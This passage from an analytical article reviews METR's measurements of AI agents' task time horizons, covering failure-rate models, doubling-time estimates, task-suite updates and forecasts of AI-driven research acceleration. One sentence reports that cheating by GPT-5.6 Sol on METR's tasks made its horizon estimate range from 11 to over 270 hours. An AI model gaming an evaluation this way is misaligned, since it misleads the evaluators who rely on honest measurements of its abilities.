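When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls over time, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. At 0.37, the formula gives a 22% success rate after eight half-lives, which agrees with the human results on 12-hour tasks.

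These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. When k is 0.6, an agent does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Its 80% horizon is 15% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon.

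Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a value of k closer to the human one, because its 80% horizon was so short relative to its 50% horizon. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. METR's penalty may explain part of the discrepancy, since METR did not correct it until a month after Ord's post.

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models and the logistic curve slightly better overall. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell such curves apart by their failure rates on very easy tasks, and METR has only 228 tasks of all lengths.

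There is also a problem with inferring from k that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, and tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The hazard rate never changes within any task. The agent's average success rates are:

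| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 hours | 0.2% | 46% | 23% |

The first hour reduces the average success rate by 29%, but the ninth hour reduces it by only about 9%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes at eight hours are on easy tasks, not because the agent has become more reliable. Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and it applies equally to Hamilton's evidence. It could also explain why people seem to have a lower k than agents, since METR combined the results of many testers, who differed in skill and in how soon they gave up.

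METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for a given agent. GPT-5 passed all six attempts on a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed all six on another third. If it had a 50% chance on every one of these tasks, it would pass all six attempts on only one in 64. A large part of its failures came from the tasks it always failed, which it could not do, at least with the scaffold and budget it had, rather than from chance slips on tasks it could do.

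### What two attempts at the same task reveal

Zhao proved that a success curve can't show whether the hazard rate falls within tasks. A curve that appears to show a falling rate could equally come from tasks with constant or rising rates, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate but varied the rate between tasks. Fitting a Weibull curve to the combined results gave a k of 0.53, although the true value within each task was 1.

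Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant, because the task's difficulty stays the same. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete an equally difficult two-hour task once, since both require two hours without a failure. The share of one-hour tasks that an agent passes on both of two attempts should then equal its single-attempt success rate on two-hour tasks. This holds however much the tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths.

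If the hazard rate rises during a task, an agent is more likely to pass a one-hour task twice than a two-hour task once, because it avoids the riskier second hour. The share of one-hour tasks passed twice will then match the ordinary success rate at some length under two hours. If the hazard rate falls, the matching length will be over two hours. Zhao measured the distance from one hour to the matching length in doublings, so a constant hazard rate gives 1, a rising rate less than 1, and a falling rate more than 1.

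Zhao applied the test to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs for TH1 and 24,008 for TH1.1. For Opus 4.5 on TH1, the distance was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.79. This means the model was about as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass an 81-minute task once. No model had an interval entirely above 1, so the test gave no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks. The five strongest models on TH1 all had intervals entirely below 1, which suggests that the rate rises.

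A technical fault might make runs that METR launched at the same time fail together, which would make repeated results look too similar and the distance too short. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The intervals for the five TH1 models stayed below 1. On TH1.1, only five of the ten strongest models had enough such pairs, and three of those five had intervals below 1.

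The TH1.1 result also depends on the human times. With all tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1, but none did with only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Zhao could not determine whether this came from errors in the estimated times or from differences between the tasks.

The test also assumes that success follows a logistic curve as tasks get longer, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. When Zhao used only tasks of eight minutes or more, four of the five TH1 models still had intervals below 1. A single author did this work, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so it needs an independent check.

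Even if the numbers are right, they don't prove that agents become more error-prone as they work. An agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest would have a distance of 0, because its second attempt would always have the same result as its first. Longer tasks may instead be more likely to require something the agent can't do. To distinguish this from a build-up of errors, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, for example by ending it at successive stages, and repeating the runs at each length. METR's data contain each task at only one length.

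Researchers can also read the records of agents' runs to find where the agents went wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model do this for 95 failed runs by teams of agents on other benchmarks. The mistake that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

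This supports Ord's original suggestion that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. However, the sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. The 18% also doesn't show that the hazard rate is highest at the start, because an agent may keep working or waiting long after it goes wrong, which makes the mistake appear earlier as a share of the run.

### Is a 50% success rate useful?

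Marcus objected in May 2026 that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar, and that a chart based on it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Forecasters were worried at the time that Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's chart, and he replied that the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success.

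METR also publishes 80% horizons. Requiring 80% success lowers the estimate of what agents can do, but the estimates have still risen a long way. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Mythos Preview. That is roughly a quarter of the model's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but close to the 50% horizon of GPT-5 from August 2025.

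The 80% horizons are less certain, however. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's estimates of them were about ten times too long because they didn't properly allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. His statistical model put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes instead of 15. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects these differences because they fit it to the results of all tasks at each length. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

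Moss's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that early 2025 models almost always succeeded on tasks that take humans under four minutes. The statistician suggested that Moss had treated errors in METR's estimates of human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make the 80% horizon too short.

A 50% success rate is more useful when the agent's work is quick to check. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay pointed out that developers can run an agent, review its work and keep only what is good. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours, the person can check the result and do the task only if the agent has failed. When checking takes half an hour, the person spends an average of four and a half hours. When checking takes four hours, the average is eight hours, so the agent saves no time.

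When a program can check the work, you can also run the agent several times and keep a result that passes. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so six attempts would succeed on only about two thirds of them. Better models also don't necessarily reduce the time people spend checking and fixing work as much as they reduce failures. METR warns that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix.

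Marcus's objection is strongest for work that people can't easily check or that goes straight to a customer. Such work may require a success rate of 98% or 99%, and he is right that nobody has measured horizons at those levels. METR expects them to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but they could still lag years behind. If horizons double every seven months and the curves keep their shape, Ord's half-life model implies that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. The logistic curve that METR originally fitted to Opus 4.5 implies a delay of more than six and a half years.

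## How fast has the time horizon grown?

In March 2023, GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. Three years later, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The table shows both models and five released between them, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. METR calculated all the TH1 values before its March 2026 correction.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH1.1 value calculated |
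|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | before correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | before correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | before correction |
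| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | 12 hours (5–66) | after correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | none | at least 16 hours | after correction |

METR remeasured only 14 of its original 33 models when it enlarged the task suite. It left out models that were no longer available, models such as GPT-2 that needed a different scaffold, and models that were far behind the best when they came out.

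### From horizons to a doubling time

To find the trend, METR uses the models that had a longer horizon at release than every earlier model. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + t/D

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date in days, a sets the height of the line, and D is the doubling time. Every D days, the line rises by one, which means that h doubles. METR published these doubling times in January 2026:

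| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for models from before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in annual growth. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with sevenfold for a doubling time of 131 days and about 17-fold for 89 days.

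These figures probably overstate the growth rate slightly, because they precede the March correction, which lowered strong models' horizons by up to 20% and raised those of weak models. In April 2026, Lee gave GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's rose from 3.5 minutes to 4, there would be 6.0 doublings between them instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer.

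### Why new tasks changed the trend

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1, mainly because the new tasks steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for recent ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the first and last of these models, account for part of the change. They came out about 986 days apart. Their horizons are 5.7 doublings apart on TH1, or about 172 days per doubling, and 6.5 doublings apart on TH1.1, or about 151 days per doubling. The rest of the change comes from the models in between, especially GPT-5, and from METR fitting the two lines to slightly different sets of models.

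METR describes progress as 20% more rapid on TH1.1. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings in a year.

The new figure is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but it still moved more than chance alone should have moved it. The interval shows how far the doubling time might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which can happen because it has no strict rule for selecting tasks. Another careful evaluator using different software tasks could therefore get a noticeably different doubling time for the same models.

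The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is a weak test of the new suite because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1. Instead, it combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before. Combining two suites may explain part of the worse fit, since GPT-3.5's horizon might have fallen on the new tasks as GPT-4's did.

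### When the best models outgrew the tasks

METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind its original chart took contractors eight hours or less. Even in TH1.1, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, which is too few to tell a very strong model from an even stronger one.

Suppose all five tasks take exactly 16 hours, and success falls with task length at a slope of 0.5. On average, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 2.5 of them (50%), one with a 32-hour horizon should pass 3.1 (62%), and one with a 64-hour horizon should pass 3.7 (73%). Doubling the horizon adds only about half a task to the expected score, and a single faulty or unusually easy task can change the score by more.

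This is why METR reported only a lower limit for Mythos Preview's time horizon on 8 May 2026 and warned against relying on values above 16 hours. Until then, METR had updated the chart one model at a time, and Mythos Preview was the last point on the version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed in October. METR did test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but cheating left estimates of its horizon ranging from 11 hours to more than 270.

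If Mythos Preview's time horizon were exactly 16 hours, the lower limit, horizons would have doubled about every four and a half months since GPT-4. This is close to the TH1.1 trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days (4.3 months). A longer horizon would mean faster growth.

Marcus was right that the suite could still measure horizons at higher success rates. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, two doublings short of 16 hours. At the recent pace, those doublings would have taken roughly six to nine months. The 80% horizon could therefore replace the 50% horizon only for a while, and with some loss of accuracy because it is more sensitive to the choice of fitted curve.

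### The update of November 2026

METR's longer-term solution was a new task suite, TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026. Its added tasks are meant to be long enough to challenge the newest public models, but their length also makes them expensive to time.

METR usually has about four people attempt a task, and it has paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. Four successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000, and any failed attempts would cost more on top of that. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR already lacked usable human times for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the longest new tasks are also estimates.

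An evaluator can also estimate task difficulty from the results of AI systems, for example with item-response theory, without timing people. But the resulting scale isn't in hours, so the evaluator still has to establish how it relates to human time before using it to estimate a time horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues also introduced a capability index called MCI. The best-known index of this type is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the ECI can include many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, but that this makes its scores harder to interpret. An index can therefore keep tracking progress when the human times for long tasks are doubtful, but a manager can't tell from its scores whether a model can do an hour's work or a week's.

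The November update reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. This is between the 89 and 131 days that METR reported in January for different periods, so it isn't evidence that growth has sped up further. Newsroom America also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original estimate was seven months. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

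Agents reportedly did worse on METR's costlier tasks, and they did poorly on its tests of judgment. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore best describe progress on work that is cheap to set up and check. A benchmark with more costly tasks could show lower horizons but the same doubling time if agents were improving equally fast on those tasks. Putz's doubts about measuring such trends suggest that METR doesn't yet know whether agents are improving that fast.

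The new trend also depends on how difficulty rises beyond the old suite's longest tasks. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons will seem to stall while models keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended two plots for checking this whenever a suite gains longer tasks. One shows each task's estimated difficulty against the time humans take to complete it, and the other shows each system's chance of success at every task length. Kinniment and colleagues included diagnostics for their time horizons and a set of robustness checks.

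### Has growth accelerated?

In METR's January figures, growth since 2024 looks about twice as fast as growth since 2019. The new tasks make the difference look larger, but it also appears in TH1, which doesn't include them. The TH1 doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019 and 109 days for models since 2024.

The starting date matters more. The January values for four models on TH1.1 show how uneven growth was:

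| Period | Change in horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 min | 0.5 | 27 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2024 to February 2025) | 5 to 60 min | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 60 to 320 min | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Time horizons hardly grew for more than a year after GPT-4, then grew twelvefold in nine months. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period but includes all nine months of fast growth. Growth in 2025 was slower than in those nine months, but still almost twice as fast as the long-run trend, in which horizons double about every six and a half months. Each of these horizons has a wide confidence interval (GPT-4o's is 3 to 10 minutes), so the exact growth rates are unreliable.

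The leap coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's first was o1, released in full in December 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up around then, using METR's horizons and three other measures. These were the ECI and two other indices, one of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without using outside tools.

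Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's results up to a certain date, checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. The simplest curve was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Epoch used the logarithms of METR's horizons, so for that measure a straight line meant steady exponential growth and only an upward bend counted as acceleration.

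Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The test doesn't show whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up.

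A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. They showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not been training models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch's result shows acceleration on those tasks but is limited as evidence about AI in general.

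The small number of models is another reason for caution. In January, TH1.1 had only 11 models that had set a record when they came out, and METR gave no confidence interval for the doubling time since 2024. Epoch partly addressed this problem by selecting models in four different ways, one of which used all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setters. It reached the same broad conclusions each time. Together with the change within TH1, this makes it unlikely that new tasks or a few models that scored high by chance produced the whole acceleration after 2024.

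METR's March 2025 paper found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a fixed date. But that comparison ended with the models of March 2025, when there were few reasoning models to include, so it can't settle which curve fits best. METR also considers an S-shaped curve a poor choice, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the data can't show where such a curve would level off.

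The evidence for a further speed-up in early 2026 is much weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above the earlier trend line, with twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee argued that the jump might be a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Noise in the time horizon estimates makes the growth rate uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later, which means a doubling every 3.3 months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 was five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 5.2 months, which is slower growth than METR's trend since 2023. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the doubling time was two months, which is more than twice as fast as the trend. Marcus added in May that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend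 on the ECI, which measures a broader range of abilities.

Stronger evidence of a recent speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed its employees between August and October. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which measures benchmark performance and not task length. The main result, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

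This result relies on unreleased models. Zvi acknowledges that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos caused a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer internal models.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the AECI could exaggerate the change because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second reason also applies to time horizons, which hardly grew between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

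The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with great uncertainty. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These inputs include more than training compute, so the finding doesn't directly contradict METR's. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

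## How is the trend projected into the future?

The simplest projection assumes that time horizons will keep doubling at their past rate. It needs a starting horizon h₀, a target horizon h and a doubling time D:

time to reach the target = D × log₂(h ÷ h₀)

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. Starting from Opus 4.6, METR's three doubling times of January 2026 give these dates:

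| Doubling time | Working week (40 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The projected dates for reaching a working month span 13 months, mainly because the three doubling times are based on data starting in different years. Sampling error in the doubling time has a smaller effect. METR's 95% interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a date between March and October 2027. The other two starting years give dates outside that range.

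Projecting from a single model adds another source of error. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even with a fixed doubling time of 131 days, the trend could reach a working month at any time from July 2026 to November 2027. A line fitted through many models depends less on any one of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, fits such lines to METR's data. Its line for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches a working month in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. Its line for models since 2019 reaches a working month in November 2028, so the choice of starting year again matters more than the sampling error.

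The September 2027 date is later than the table's June 2027 because Opus 4.6 was above the trend. The line Malo and colleagues fitted implies a horizon of only about 7 hours in February 2026. Their range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. Requiring an 80% success rate delays the projected date for a one-working-month horizon to September 2028 on the faster line and August 2030 on the slower one.

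### How earlier projections turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She went above the trend because growth might have sped up, and she put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40.

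Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too low. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

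Her revised forecast fits the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November better than her first forecast does. At that rate, 12 hours in February would become about 96 hours by the end of December. Starting instead from the 7 hours on the fitted line gives about 57 hours, still more than twice her original median.

In their back-test, Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models released before late February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. This trend also underestimated horizons. All eight models had longer horizons than it predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. At a doubling time of seven months, horizons would take about 13 months to grow that much.

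Eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be, because METR measured all eight models on largely the same tasks. A group of unusually easy long tasks would raise all eight time horizons. Still, forecasts made from the long-run trend in early 2025 and in January 2026 would both have been too low.

### Estimating horizons that METR has not measured

Malo and colleagues' data end with models released in April 2026. For newer models, forecasters sometimes infer a horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They fit a line between the ECI scores and the logarithms of the horizons of models that METR has measured, then use it to convert a new model's score into a horizon. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five ECI points.

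Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than one with a 12-hour horizon. At five points per doubling, the inferred horizon is 48 hours. If the true rate were four points per doubling, the horizon would be 68 hours, and if it were six, 38 hours. The error grows with the score difference from the last measured model. At a difference of 20 points, rates of four and six points per doubling give 384 and 121 hours.

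The larger problem is that a horizon inferred from ECI scores contains no new evidence about long tasks. A model can gain ECI points by answering more science or mathematics questions, and its inferred horizon then rises even though nobody has tested it on longer software tasks. Malo and colleagues plotted the ECI scores of 12 models from September 2026 but chose not to use them to extend METR's trend, because the two scales come from different tests.

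Naam argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly exceed the length of the research tasks that AI systems complete inside AI companies, and that the gap is growing. Converting ECI scores to horizons can't address this objection, because at best the conversion predicts how a model would score on METR's tasks.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate forever. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. Horizons would then reach a working month in January 2029 instead of June 2027. Progress could slow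 even more than this, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

A second limit concerns reinforcement learning, which probably produced much of the rapid growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing spending.

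Suppose reinforcement learning uses 2% of a company's training compute, and total training compute doubles every year. The company can increase its reinforcement learning compute tenfold in a year by raising the share to 10%. Once the share is 50%, the company could at most quadruple that compute in a year, even if it stopped all other training. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the total.

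The argument is sound, but dating the slowdown requires knowing how companies divide their computing power. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year. METR's staff also saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. They were not confident in this conclusion, because their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more information.

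### Reasons to expect faster growth

In a faster-than-exponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, a time horizon that starts at 12 hours reaches a working month in April 2027, two months earlier than with steady doubling. It reaches a working year in January 2028, eight months earlier. The doubling times never add up to more than 1,310 days, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The two trends are hard to tell apart over the next few doublings, but they eventually lead to very different predictions.

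An infinite horizon would mean only that longer tasks were no harder for the model, and Cotra gives a reason why this might happen. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the last. But a month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others carrying it out.

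Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from knowing things about it that nobody has written down, and dividing a six-month project so that workers could do without that knowledge might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. If she is right that long projects are easier to divide, horizons measured in weeks may be a weaker indicator of difficulty than horizons measured in hours. One of her colleagues has suggested using the time a large team would need instead.

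The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, based its original forecasting model on METR's time horizons. The group used it to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group picked a time horizon to represent this ability and calculated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI system would need to reach it.

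In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that this method had huge weaknesses. They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about how far the trend would bend upwards, which made a large difference to the forecast dates. Lifland and his coauthors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, so time horizons are no longer the main basis for one of the best-known forecasts that used them.

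### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, progress can become self-reinforcing. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests that this has begun, because METR attributed most of the company's roughly twofold acceleration to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure for all developers might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

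METR acknowledges that much of the key evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations, even for those who saw it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

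His reasons may be good, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgment for the most important claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration. The public evidence for that claim is weaker than the public evidence for the acceleration itself.

The main competing explanation is higher spending, which Imas and Garicano emphasise, and AI companies certainly had more to spend. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

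That money can also pay for researchers, data and experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. METR had data on several of these inputs, so it may have had good reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

Any projection depends on why the pace has increased. If the cause is spending, the faster pace should hold only while budgets keep growing quickly. If the cause is AI speeding up research, better models could speed it up further, and extending even the recent trend in a straight line would be too cautious.

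### How much faster must researchers be?

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

Overall progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate and in how much AI contributed.

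Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate would require nine times as much labour, and doubling it four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the increase in labour needed by now may be about tenfold.

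In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this closely matches her figure, but METR called the polls very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and finishing individual tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Code output gives another rough check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), lead author of METR's original paper, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his analysis. By Cotra's method, doubling labour would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast but speed up overall progress by only about 20%. Kwa's estimate is therefore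 compatible with METR's conclusion but only weakly supports it.

Even a large speed-up may not sustain itself. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. In his model, the range of research tasks that AI systems can do must grow fast enough that the tasks left to people don't hold up progress. The computing power needed to run these systems on each task must also fall fast enough that a fixed supply can cover all the tasks they can do.

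In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress can accelerate only if this figure is at least 2. The other condition, on new tasks, is met by a wide margin. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. His model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

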